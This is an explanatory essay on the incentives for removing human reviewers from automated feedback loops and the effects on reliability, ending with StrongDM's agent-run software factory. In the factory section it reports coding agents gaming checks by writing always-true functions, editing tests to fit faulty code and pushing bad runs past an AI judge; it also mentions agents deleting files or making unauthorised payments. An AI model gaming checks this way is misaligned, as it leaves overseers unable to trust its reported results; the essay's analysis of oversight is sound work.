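# Removing humans from automated feedback loops: the incentives and the effects on reliability

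## What a feedback loop is and what a human does in it

A feedback loop is a repeating cycle in which a system acts, someone or something measures the result, and the measurement shapes the next action. In central heating, a thermostat set to 20 degrees Celsius repeatedly compares the air temperature with that setting, switching the boiler on when the room is colder and off when it is warm enough. Organisations run similar cycles on a larger scale. A software company releases a change, watches for failures and releases the next one; an advertising system shows an advert, counts the clicks and adjusts what it shows. In many of these cycles, a person reads the measurement or approves the next step. Waiting for that person takes time and costs money, which gives the organisation a reason to remove them. The effect on reliability depends a good deal on what the person had been doing.

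Engineers distinguish open loops from closed ones. In an open loop, the action does not depend on the result. For example, a boiler on a timer burns from six until eight however warm the house is. A thermostat closes the loop by feeding the temperature back as an input. In debates about automation, a closed loop must also run from measurement to next action without waiting for a person. A workshop where the manager counts the rejects each evening and resets the machine by hand has feedback, but its loop is not closed under this stricter definition.

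Calling every automated system a loop can mislead. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of the language of loops, points out that a robot's control circuit returns the outcome of each movement to the controller, while a decision system draws on many sources and nobody routinely sends the outcome back to them. For example, a program that turns down loan applications receives no data on whether the rejected applicants would have repaid. Such a system cannot correct itself, and its mistakes last until somebody complains.

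### In the loop and on the loop

A human is in the loop when they must approve or correct each action before it takes effect, and on the loop when they watch a running system and can intervene but do not approve each action. If a thermostat had to message its owner and wait for a reply before lighting the boiler, the owner would be in the loop. An owner who sat beside an ordinary thermostat, ready to switch it off, would be on the loop.

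Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, liken the human in the loop to a gate and the human on the loop to a switch. They distinguish the two by what happens when the person is absent. A system with a gate produces no output, while a system with a switch keeps running. The difference is easy to overlook on a screen, where one program may wait for a click on "approve" and another may act after thirty seconds unless somebody clicks "cancel". If the operator is away, only the second program acts.

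The same person can hold several positions at once. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to correct. A person can still influence the braking by adjusting its sensitivity beforehand. Oversight can happen in advance, in real time, or afterwards through a review of the logs, which can improve later decisions but not the ones already made.

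*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, found near-universal agreement that a human in the loop is the current default. Interviewees also widely expected people to move from being in the loop to being on the loop. One interviewee, who wholeheartedly supported human approval in the energy industry, still expected to "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grew.

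### The jobs a person does

A "human in the loop" can serve several purposes, though people speak of it as one safeguard. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a law review article, lists nine roles that a lawmaker might want the person to play. Several have nothing to do with accuracy, such as slowing the system down or preserving someone's job. Five functions bear directly on reliability, and an organisation that removes the person loses all five unless it reassigns them to someone or something else.

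A human's most obvious role in a feedback loop is to catch errors. A reviewer is a human or an AI model that checks an action before it takes effect. The reviewer's detection rate is the share of faulty actions it catches. An escaped error is a faulty action that takes effect because nothing caught it.

Noticing that the goal itself is wrong takes a different skill. In *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, the management theorist Chris Argyris (1977) gave the example of a thermostat, which corrects the temperature of a room but cannot correct its own setting. Automated loops usually pursue a proxy measure, a number that stands in for what the organisation or the public wants, as clicks stand in for interest. Crootof and colleagues describe an algorithm that had to land a simulated plane on an aircraft carrier with as little force as possible. Its solution was to crash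 the plane. The enormous force overflowed the program's memory and registered as a tiny one, so the crashes received perfect scores, and a reviewer who looked only at the scores would have approved them.

Stopping the system requires someone who is watching it and has the authority and time to halt it. Repairing it requires someone who understands it and can see what state it is in. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, an instrument showed a valve as closed when it was open, and no instrument showed whether water covered the reactor core. The staff responded to the faults they could see by taking steps that uncovered the core. Automation tends to make repair harder over time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) takes up Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that operators' skills fade as the machine does more, so they are least prepared when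 intervention matters most.

Finally, somebody has to answer for the result. In 2017 the American destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship and ten sailors died. The display showing which station controlled the steering used type so small that neither helmsman realised the wrong station was steering. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, Crootof and colleagues write, and then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same navigation system. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns of such "scapegoating", because human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail for reasons outside the human's control. Blaming a person who had no means to prevent an accident does not improve reliability, and may draw attention away from the design that caused it.

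### Counting the errors that escape

For the error-catching job there is a simple formula:

escaped errors = actions × fault rate × (1 − detection rate)

Suppose a team makes 100 software changes a day, 5% of them are faulty, and a human reviewer catches 60% of the faulty ones. The reviewer catches three of the five faulty changes, and two reach users. Now suppose AI models make 1,000 changes a day, only 2% are faulty, and nobody reviews them. All 20 faulty changes reach users. In both cases, 2% of all changes are faulty and reach users, so a manager who tracks only that percentage will see no difference, even though users get ten times as many new faults every day.

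To bring the AI-run process back down to two escaped errors a day, the company would need a reviewer who catches 90% of the errors, or models that get only 0.2% of changes wrong. The original reviewer would have to read ten times as many changes to keep catching 60% of the errors, and would still let eight through each day.

The fault rates here are invented, but the 60% has some basis. *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (Boehm and Basili, 2001) reports that peer reviews catch between 31% and 93% of defects, with a median of around 60%. The studies behind these figures are old and concern code that people wrote. The width of the range matters more than the median. With a reviewer who catches 31% of errors, the team with 100 changes would let through about three and a half errors a day. With one who catches 93%, it would let through roughly one every three days.

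A reviewer's detection rate can also fall as approvals accumulate. Mitchell and colleagues discuss AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks in several steps using software tools and often stop to ask the user's permission. People who must keep granting it develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also show automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. So a reviewer who catches 60% of the faults among 100 changes may well catch a far smaller share among 1,000. If the reviewer ends up approving everything, the detection rate is zero and the review delays changes without preventing any faults. Baum and Laux would not call that oversight, even though a human is formally in the loop.

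Two reviewers who each catch 60% of errors would together catch 84%, leaving 0.8 errors a day instead of two, but only if their misses are independent. A second reviewer helps less if both tend to miss the same errors. Similarly, a checker who tends to make the same mistakes as the maker (correlated errors) is likely to miss those mistakes. Boehm and Basili report that peer reviews, analysis tools and testing catch different classes of defects, which is a good argument for combining different kinds of check.

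The harm from escaped errors depends on how long each one runs unnoticed and whether anyone can undo it, as well as on how many there are. Two errors that each run for a week add up to 336 hours of faulty service. Twenty errors that a monitoring system finds and reverses within five minutes add up to less than two hours. If every hour of fault does equal damage, the second process does far less harm, even without a reviewer. This comparison fails when an action is irreversible, and Mitchell and colleagues list deleting files, leaking private data and making unauthorised payments among the things an agent may do. Errors also differ greatly in severity. In an analysis of nine large IBM products that Boehm and Basili cite, about 0.3% of the defects accounted for about 90% of the downtime. A reviewer who catches a respectable share of defects but misses those few prevents little of the downtime.

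### Why a good average is not enough

People often estimate an AI model's fault rate from a test that reports average accuracy on a single try. This can be badly misleading for a system that nobody is watching. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions formed 136 families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models scored 96% to 98%. The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer all four variants in a family correctly on four tries each, with no errors in the 16 answers. The average for the same five models was about 86%.

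Small differences in the headline score grew much larger when all 16 tries had to be right. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 trailed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points under the stricter requirement.

If a model with 97% accuracy made its mistakes at random, it would get 16 tries in a row right only about 61% of the time (0.97^16). The leading models do much better than that because their mistakes cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every run, and the other half from questions that it got right on some runs and wrong on others. This clustering makes a model more reliable on most inputs but less reliable on a few. A closed loop that receives one of those few inputs every morning will fail every morning, and running the model again will seldom help. Even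 when one correct answer in four tries was enough, the top five models reached only 97% to 98%. A person watching might notice the repeated failure and handle that case some other way.

The 86% figure doesn't predict performance on ordinary office work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already answered wrongly, and about three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images. The study also doesn't show that people are more consistent, because its human volunteers tried only one question from each family, once each. They got 90.8% right, which is below the best models' single-try scores.

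### Worley's case for needing a person

Worley (2024), in *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues for keeping the feedback loop dependent on people. He is worried about AI that threatens human survival, but the reasoning also applies to smaller failures. An open-loop system carries out a plan but cannot revise it in light of the results, so someone else has to improve it. If an open-loop paperclip machine makes too few paperclips, it will go on doing so until a person adjusts it, whereas a closed-loop machine with suitable circuits can raise its own output. Each time a person has to adjust the machine, they have a chance to ask whether more paperclips are a good idea. Worley would therefore restrict AI that changes its own behaviour without a training process that has a human in the loop, probably through a moratorium aimed especially at AIs that improve themselves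 or train other AIs. He guesses that this "perhaps makes us 20% safer".

He acknowledges several weak points. No real system is perfectly open, because its effects on the world can come back to influence it. Two open-loop systems can combine into a closed one. A language model that never modifies itself can still change its behaviour through its memory of earlier exchanges. People might mistake a closed-loop system for an open one until they can no longer control it. People will also keep improving open-loop systems, which can become dangerous even if a human stays in the loop.

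The essay *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* helps explain why a rule of this kind would be hard to write, because whether a loop is closed depends on the world around the model as well as on the model. Text that a language model produces ends up on web pages, and developers train the next version on those pages, which creates a loop that nobody set out to build. Worley does not list a further difficulty. His approach gives a person the chance to judge, but the value of that chance depends on how often the person catches problems. If a tired engineer approves every improvement, the system is about as safe as it would have been without an engineer.

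In a comment under the post, Jordan Reynolds said that industry has run closed loops since the mid-1990s. According to Reynolds, most advanced process manufacturing uses closed-loop control that incorporates neural networks or similar methods, and so do self-driving cars, ventilation systems and even ovens. Engineers set fixed limits on how fast, how far and in which direction these controllers may move a setting, and Reynolds thought any rule about humans in the loop should start from that experience. The comment shows that such loops are common, but it gives no failure rates from which to judge their safety.

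Worley and Reynolds disagree less than the exchange suggests. An engineer who sets the limits exercises human judgement in advance, and a controller that moves a valve between two stops is very different from an AI that trains its successor. Limits work well where someone can list the settings and say which values are safe, as in the cooling of a data centre. Mitchell and colleagues observe that nobody can list every sequence of actions open to an AI agent, because developers build agents to be flexible. A company can cap what its agent spends and deny it access to the customer database, but a task such as "fix this program" has no safe range of values to set.

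## Why organisations take the human reviewer out

A reviewer slows a feedback loop down, and the delay matters more as the rest of the loop gets faster. Suppose an AI model takes 10 minutes to make a change, which then waits 240 minutes for a person to approve it. Removing the reviewer cuts each turn of the loop from 250 minutes to 10, making it 25 times faster.

Suppose a newer model does the same work in one minute. The cycle time falls from 250 minutes to 241 if the reviewer stays, which hardly anyone would notice, and to one minute if the reviewer is removed.

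| AI's working time | Cycle with a 240-minute review | Cycle without review | Speed-up from removing review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 300 minutes | 60 minutes | 5 times |
| 10 minutes | 250 minutes | 10 minutes | 25 times |
| 1 minute | 241 minutes | 1 minute | 241 times |

Removing the reviewer speeds up the process by a factor of 1 + (review time ÷ AI time), which grows without limit as the AI time shrinks. This is a case of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that says improving one step of a process helps less as the other steps take up more of the total time. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* applies the law to high-frequency trading, where programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, improving the algorithm can at most double the firm's speed.

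Removing the review saves the same 240 minutes per turn in every row of the table, but the faster the model, the more turns the organisation gives up by waiting. Running around the clock without the review, the 10-minute model could complete 144 turns a day and the one-minute model 1,440. With the review, either completes fewer than six. The lost turns matter to a team that improves its product by repeatedly trying something and measuring the result, though not to one that needs a single good answer by Friday.

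A real benchmark gives figures close to the invented ones. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reworks the results of GDPval, a set of professional tasks on which OpenAI compares AI models with human experts. An expert needs 404 minutes for an average task. GPT-5, a 2025 model, drafts an answer in about 4.5 minutes, and an expert takes 109 minutes to grade a draft, which Lijo uses as a stand-in for review. Dropping the review would cut the cycle from 113.5 minutes to 4.5, again a factor of 25. With the review in place, even a model that drafted instantly would make the process only 3.7 times as fast as an expert working alone. But dropping the review risks letting poor drafts through. Graders preferred GPT-5's draft to the expert's own work only 39% of the time, and nobody knows how many of the other drafts would have been good enough to use.

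An organisation can also shorten the review instead of removing it, especially if most of its 240 minutes is spent in a queue. With a 24-minute review and the one-minute model, the loop takes 25 minutes, which is nearly ten times faster. But removing the reviewer would make it another 25 times faster, and an even faster model would increase that gain.

### When the work outgrows the reviewers

If the changes do not depend on one another, people can review many of them at once, so a higher volume mainly requires more reviewers rather than causing longer delays. At 15 minutes per review, a team that goes from 100 changes a day to 1,000 needs 250 hours of review a day instead of 25, or about 31 full-time reviewers instead of about three.

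*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) gives the condition for real review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs, L the time each one needs and C the reviewer time available. Once V × L exceeds C, reviewers either skip some outputs or read each one less carefully, and the detection rate falls in both cases. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers offsets only 2.6 years of growth.

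Naito's growth rates are assumptions, and the argument concerns institutions that cannot control how much work they receive. One example is the Japan Patent Office, which received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November. The trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. By contrast, a company that runs its own AI models can slow them to the pace of its reviewers, but it then loses much of the speed it wanted from them.

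### Paying someone to look for rare errors

Even a reviewer who is always available needs an incentive to check carefully. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) shows that this incentive becomes more expensive to provide as the AI improves. The paper builds on 2025 work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School, who called the problem the "human-AI contracting paradox".

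In their model, an AI gets a share p of its outputs wrong. A reviewer chooses how much effort, e, to put into checking, and that effort catches an error with probability q(e). This is the detection rate, except that it now depends on how hard the reviewer tries. The final output is wrong only if the AI makes an error and the reviewer misses it, so:

accuracy = 1 − p(1 − q(e))

The organisation cannot observe effort, so suppose it pays a bonus R for every correct output. Effort costs the reviewer c(e) in time and tedium. A reviewer who makes no effort still collects the bonus whenever the AI is right, so the gain from trying comes only from the errors they catch:

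net gain from effort = R × p × q(e) − c(e)

A reviewer who cares only about pay will add effort until one more unit costs as much as it brings in. Writing c′ and q′ for the change that one more unit of effort makes, this happens when R × p × q′(e) = c′(e), or:

R = c′(e) ÷ (p × q′(e))

To hold effort at a given level, the organisation must set a bonus proportional to 1/p, because everything else on the right-hand side is fixed.

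Yin and colleagues illustrate their results with simple curves, q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, for which the formula becomes R = e/p. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, getting a reviewer to catch 60% of its errors takes a bonus of 12 units per correct output. The bonus rises to 120 units at an error rate of 0.5% and 1,200 at 0.05%, although the effort costs the reviewer 0.18 units in all three cases. The reviewer earns almost all of the money for outputs that the AI got right unaided. At a 0.5% error rate, a reviewer who approves everything earns 99.5% of the possible bonuses, and one who catches 60% of the errors earns 99.8%.

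Fines have the same problem, because pay in the model cannot be negative and a fine large enough to matter would exceed the wage. Spot checks and comparisons with other reviewers also fail if they reward only correct answers. But the result for general pay rules is weaker than the one for simple bonuses. Yin and colleagues prove that under any rule based only on accuracy, the required pay grows without limit as p approaches zero, but for a reviewer indifferent to risk, the lower bound they prove grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. As the error rate falls from 5% to 0.05%, 1/p rises a hundredfold, while its logarithm rises only about two and a half times. A more elaborate scheme, such as a prize for a month without errors, might therefore cost far less than a flat bonus.

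The proposed remedy is to plant errors. On a random share of tasks, the organisation shows the reviewer a wrong AI output for which it already knows the right answer, and it pays a bonus for each one the reviewer corrects. The reviewer cannot tell which tasks these are without checking, so they have an incentive to check them all. With the same curves, the reviewer's best level of effort equals the share of planted tasks multiplied by the bonus, and does not depend on the AI's own error rate. Planting errors in 10% of tasks and paying 6 units for each correction would sustain the 60% detection rate at an average cost of 0.36 units per task, however good the AI became. The organisation can make the planted errors by altering good outputs or by reusing old AI mistakes that people had corrected. The old mistakes are harder to spot because they are real.

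I would expect this to work better in data labelling, the use Yin and colleagues have in mind, than in a fast loop.

In a live system, someone has to remove the planted faults that the reviewer misses before they do damage, and the review still takes as long as it did. The evidence is also thin. Yin and colleagues tested the method on existing survey and protein data with simulated workers who followed the assumed effort curves, so the study didn't test whether real reviewers stay attentive through hours of approvals.

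According to *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Wharton's summary of research by Bastani and Cachon, a rational organisation may delay adopting a better AI, prefer a less reliable one that keeps people alert, or rely entirely on the AI, without human review, and accept occasional failures. Bastani and Cachon also find that reviewers cost less when the AI is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, because people then know where to look.

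### When checking costs more than doing

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the problem from one reviewer to the whole economy. They line up all tasks from the easiest to automate (i = 0) to the hardest (i = 1) and give each task two costs:

cost to automate = i ÷ K

cost to verify = w × t ÷ S

K is computing power together with the knowledge an AI can draw on. In the second formula, w is the expert's wage, t is the time before the outcome shows whether the work was right, and S is the expert's stock of experience. t can range from milliseconds for a compiler error to years for a venture capital investment. Catalini and colleagues count all of t as part of the cost because the person who approved the work remains answerable for it during that time. Experience lowers the cost because an experienced expert can often predict the outcome without waiting for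 it.

A firm automates a task when doing so costs less than the wage, and it can afford to check the result when checking costs less than its verification budget. Tasks that pass both tests are safe to automate. Catalini and colleagues call the tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check the "Runaway Risk Zone". Doubling the available computing halves the cost of automating every task but leaves the cost of checking unchanged, so the zone grows as computing gets cheaper. They argue that firms will deploy unchecked AI in this zone because the firm keeps the savings, while much of the harm arrives late or falls on others.

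The supply of reviewers may shrink at the same time. In the model, people gain experience through routine work or simulated practice, and lose it at a steady rate. If AI takes over juniors' routine work, fewer of them become experts, S falls, and verification gets more expensive. Catalini and colleagues cite a finding that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 16% in occupations exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. This is consistent with their account but does not test it, because the finding is about employment, not the ability to check AI work.

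Two papers examine the people who remain in the loop. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) model workers who overrate an AI and cut their own effort too far, so a better AI can lower the pair's output. In *The Institutional Window*, Bauer (2026) models professionals who keep their skill by working through cases themselves, and who learn only when the AI fails. They have to work through more cases when failures are rarer, 75% of them if the AI fails 30% of the time and 92% if it fails 10% of the time. These percentages depend on assumed rates of learning and forgetting. There is some evidence that skills fade. Bauer cites an observational study in which doctors' detection of precancerous growths in colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI, though other researchers dispute that the AI caused the drop.

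Catalini and colleagues do not calibrate their model to data. They take the wage, the verification budget and the growth of computing power as given, and their charts are illustrations. The gap widens largely because they include computing power in only one of the two formulas. They classify any check that a machine can perform, such as an automated software test, as part of doing the work. How fast the gap widens in practice therefore depends on how much checking machines can take over, which the model cannot determine. Their warning about using AI to check AI depends on the systems making correlated errors, and they assume the size of that effect too.

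### When skipping the check makes sense

For a single piece of work, a check that catches every error is worth making if the error rate multiplied by the cost of a missed error exceeds the cost of the check. In October 2026, Lijo ran an experiment to test whether an AI model acting as a reviewer would follow this rule. Because the reviewer was an AI model, the results do not carry over directly to people.

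One Claude model drafted short briefs containing nine financial figures about three companies. Another reviewed each brief and could look up the figures in the companies' filings, one at a time. Its prompt set the time lost at 3 minutes per lookup and 10 hours (600 minutes) per escaped error. Checking all nine figures took 27 minutes, so a full check saved time on average only if more than 4.5% of the drafts were faulty (27 ÷ 600).

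When Lijo told the reviewer that 2% of drafts were faulty, it checked nothing in three reviews out of four. At 5%, it checked every figure in 54% of reviews, and from 10% upwards it always did. In 96% of all reviews, it looked up either all nine figures or none. Skipping the check at 2% was correct given the times in the reviewer's prompt, because an unchecked draft would lose 12 minutes on average and a full check would take 27. The experiment does not show what the skipped checks would have let through, because the batch was so small that 2% of it rounded down to zero faulty drafts.

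The reviewer did badly when it had the wrong error rate. In another part of the experiment, 30% of drafts were faulty but Lijo told the reviewer that 3% were. It then looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. In the prompt's units, the false belief saved 21 minutes of checking per draft and lost 135 minutes to escaped errors. Telling the reviewer to treat the 3% rate as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the rate as unverified but still checked nothing.

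An organisation that wants to drop review must therefore first review enough drafts to estimate the error rate well. Lijo calculates that about 67 fault-free drafts in a row would give 95% confidence that the rate is below 4.5%, the break-even point if an escaped error wastes 10 hours. If it wasted 100 hours, the break-even point would be 0.45% and the organisation would need about 670 drafts. The drafting model in the experiment made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, enough to meet the 4.5% threshold but not the 0.45% one. In a comparison on 20 sets of filings, the reviewer corrected nothing, and drafting plus review cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having the stronger model write the brief alone.

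### What a human reviewer adds

Even a reviewer who tries hard may make the result worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the human or the AI did better alone. Where that was the AI, an organisation that cared only about average accuracy would have got better results by leaving the person out.

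Most of the AI systems in those experiments were not generative, and all of them are now old. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that AI agents keep up to date by finding and coding new studies, reports the same pattern in a more recent and almost entirely different set of experiments. It also links better results to having the person and the AI handle different parts of the task. A human who approves each of the AI's outputs is not dividing the task in this way.

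Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, give a reason to think these averages understate what people can contribute. They reanalysed all 74 studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most gave participants little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Combinations did somewhat better in studies that told people how their decisions had turned out. When the AI also explained its answers, combinations tended to outperform both the person and the AI alone if people received this feedback, and to do worse than the better of the two if they didn't. Because this compares different studies, something else about them may explain the difference, and Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary the feedback directly. If they are right, reviewers should improve if they are told which of their approvals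 later failed, but not if they never learn how their approvals turned out.

Radiology provides some of the clearest evidence of how an AI can mislead a reviewer. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and a 30% error rate straight after a perfect start was likely to mislead readers, so the figures do not predict error rates in a clinic, but they do show that years of experience were not enough to protect the readers.

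A smaller study of brain scans found that experience protected readers more. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked at scans on which an AI had marked aneurysms that were not there. With the false marks, inexperienced readers rated 23.3% of these scans as unremarkable, down from 63.3%. For very experienced readers, the share stayed at 63.3%. Each of these percentages comes from only 30 readings. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) asked trainee radiologists why they had revised their assessments after seeing an AI's output. They sometimes changed a rating because the AI had pointed out something they had missed, but when they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. Organisations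 may therefore be wrong to treat a reviewer's confidence as a second opinion, because it may partly reflect the AI's.

These experiments are a limited guide to removing reviewers. Most measure average accuracy, while an organisation may keep a person mainly to stop a rare disaster or to notice that the loop is pursuing the wrong goal. "The better of the two alone" is also a demanding comparison, because an organisation often does not know in advance which one is better. When the AI is far better than the person, though, the person's own mistakes begin to matter. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives the example of "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. The human partner contributed a great deal early on, but by around 2007, according to Branwen, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

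### Competition and costs to outsiders

Competition may force some organisations to remove human reviewers they would rather keep. Branwen argues that customers want results rather than advice, so an AI that acts will tend to displace one that only makes suggestions for a person to act on. The pressure increases as AI improves, and eventually it may become worthwhile to replace the human with an AI that is worse in most respects but much faster or cheaper. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect firms with strict human oversight to fall behind those that hand decisions to AI, and possibly go out of business. They add that firms can copy an AI model and run it day and night, and that employing people brings taxes and regulations that have few equivalents for AI. Firms that expect to automate a job also stop training people to do it, which makes the automation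 more likely.

Neither work measures how often this happens. The argument is strongest where speed wins business and errors cost little or take a long time to show up, as in some kinds of trading and advertising. It is weaker where customers can see the errors and go elsewhere, or where repairs take up the time saved by removing reviewers.

Competition does more damage when outsiders bear the consequences of errors. In Lijo's experiment, an escaped error took up 600 minutes and the break-even error rate was 4.5%. If the organisation loses only a tenth of that time, and its customers or the public lose the rest, its own break-even rate rises to 45% (27 ÷ 60). With an AI that is wrong 30% of the time, skipping the check then takes an average of 18 minutes per item from the organisation, which is less than the 27 minutes for a check, but 180 minutes from everyone combined. The organisation can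 calculate correctly and still make the wrong choice for society, and a competitor that also ignores the outsiders will make the same choice.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and make decisions. A state that raised most of its revenue from AI profits, for example, would have less reason to represent its citizens. Removing one reviewer makes no visible difference to this, but if most organisations do it, people could lose much of their influence over institutions without anyone having decided on it. Kulveit and colleagues believe that this could end in permanent human disempowerment. That conclusion rests on many further assumptions, including that AI can replace people in almost every role and that governments fail to respond. The narrower claim, that a firm does not consider everyone's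 influence when it decides to remove a reviewer, holds without those assumptions.

### Reasons to keep the reviewer

Organisations also have reasons to keep people involved. Customers sometimes notice when they are removed. Qi and Wang describe how the payments company Klarna publicised a chatbot that it said did the work of hundreds of customer-service agents, then later brought human workers back because speed alone did not give customers the empathy and quality they wanted. They also cite a study of customer service in which AI made chats more efficient but substantially lowered customers' ratings. A firm that counted only chats per hour would have missed the drop in ratings. Rarer failures can also harm an organisation's reputation, and Wharton lists reputational damage among the reasons that organisations insist on a human in the loop.

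Liability can move the break-even point back. If the organisation in the example had to bear the full 600-minute loss from each escaped error, it would again check whenever the error rate exceeded 4.5%. Catalini and colleagues propose requiring firms that deploy highly autonomous AI to carry insurance or post financial guarantees in proportion to the potential harm. They concede that private insurers may be unable to cover the largest risks. To price the risks, insurers would first need incident reports and records of what the AI did. Some firms may take on liability voluntarily. In Murray's article in *Seeing real value from AI*, Catalini predicts that the firms able to understand and underwrite the risks "will be the ones that profit".

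Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, argues that clients of professional services firms cannot tell from a polished AI-assisted report whether the firm still employs anyone who could catch the AI's mistakes. A firm that does will fail less often, so it can promise compensation more cheaply, and clients can treat the promise as evidence that it employs such people. Contract law limits these promises. If a client can prove fault only half the time, the agreed compensation must be twice the loss to cover it on average, and courts in some countries refuse to enforce damages that look like a penalty. Liability also rewards low error rates however the firm achieves them, so a firm facing full liability has a strong reason to choose a better AI reviewer or an automatic rollback over a person if it prevents more harm.

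The law can require human oversight directly, as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems. Such a rule keeps a reviewer in the process but does not give them a reason to review carefully.

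## StrongDM's software factory: code that no human writes or reviews

StrongDM sells software that controls which of a company's computer systems each employee can access. In July 2025, a three-person team there began building software under rules that forbade people to write or review the code. The following February, McCarthy (2026) described the method in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* and called it a software factory. People describe what a program should do, and AI agents write it, try it out and revise it until it performs well enough. No person approves the changes along the way, so the feedback loop is closed.

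Justin McCarthy, StrongDM's co-founder and at that time its chief technology officer, traces the idea to a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 model released in October 2024. With earlier models, a long coding job accumulated misunderstandings and bugs until the program collapsed, but with the new one, he writes, further work tended to make the program more correct. A team needs this to be true before it takes people out of the loop, because if each pass adds more faults than it removes, a faster loop ruins the program sooner. McCarthy gives no measurements of the change.

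### How the factory works

The work starts with a written specification. StrongDM published one for Attractor, the coding agent at the centre of the factory. According to *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026), an account by a software developer who had visited the team, the release consists of three text files and no code. The files describe the program in great detail, and users are meant to give them to their own coding agents.

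Agents then write the program. To tell whether it works, the team first used ordinary automated tests, which are short programs that check whether the code gives an expected result, but the agents found shortcuts. A function that always returns "true" will pass a narrow test without doing anything useful, and an agent that can edit the tests can change them to match faulty code.

The team therefore switched to scenarios, each of which describes, from start to finish, something a user would want to do. The team often stores them outside the codebase, where the agents writing the program cannot see them. Machine-learning researchers hold back part of their data for the same reason, since a model cannot memorise answers it has never seen. Willison compares this to hiring an outside team of testers, which works well but is expensive when the testers are people.

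The software managed permissions across other companies' services, such as the chat program Slack and the login service Okta. Running thousands of tests an hour against the real services would have hit their usage limits and cost money, and some failures would have been dangerous to test. So the team had agents build working imitations, or "digital twins", of Okta, Jira, Slack, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. As Willison understood it, the team gave an agent a service's public documentation and told it to build a copy. Jay Taylor, who created the twins, said they were meant to be fully compatible with the popular software libraries developers use to connect to the real service. Simulated employees then joined the imitation Slack, introduced themselves and later needed access to other simulated systems.

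The last step is a score, which the team calls satisfaction:

satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user ÷ all runs

An AI model judges the runs. If it approves 970 out of 1,000, satisfaction is 97%. The team preferred this score to a pass-or-fail result because much of its software contains AI, which may handle the same request well on one run and badly on the next.

A high satisfaction score can still hide a serious fault. A scenario that makes up 1% of the runs could fail every time and leave satisfaction at 99%. In access software, that scenario might be a former employee trying to log in. A user who gets more access than they should will probably be satisfied, so the scenarios also have to include people whom the software should refuse.

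The score also depends on the judge. Suppose 90% of runs are good and the judge approves all of them, but also approves half of the bad ones. The measured score is then 95% (90% + half of 10%). The agents keep revising the program to raise this score, and they can do so by fixing the bad runs or by changing them so that the judge approves them even though they are still bad. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?*, a critique from the same week, makes a similar point that the agents are trying to score well on a proxy for user satisfaction. Hiding the scenarios makes the crudest cheating harder but doesn't solve this problem.

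### What the people still do

People write the specifications, choose and refine the scenarios, design the factory and watch the scores. They no longer read the code, but they still decide the program's purpose before the agents start. Willison describes the engineers as "semi-monitoring" the systems that build the software, which puts them somewhere between being on the loop and overseeing the work in advance.

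Repair is harder to hand over to agents. Stanford Law School's critique accepts that agent-written code may well be better than human-written code, but raises the concern that when the code fails, nobody will know why or how to fix it, because the engineers stopped reading code years earlier. Agents can also read and repair code, so this matters most for failures they cannot diagnose.

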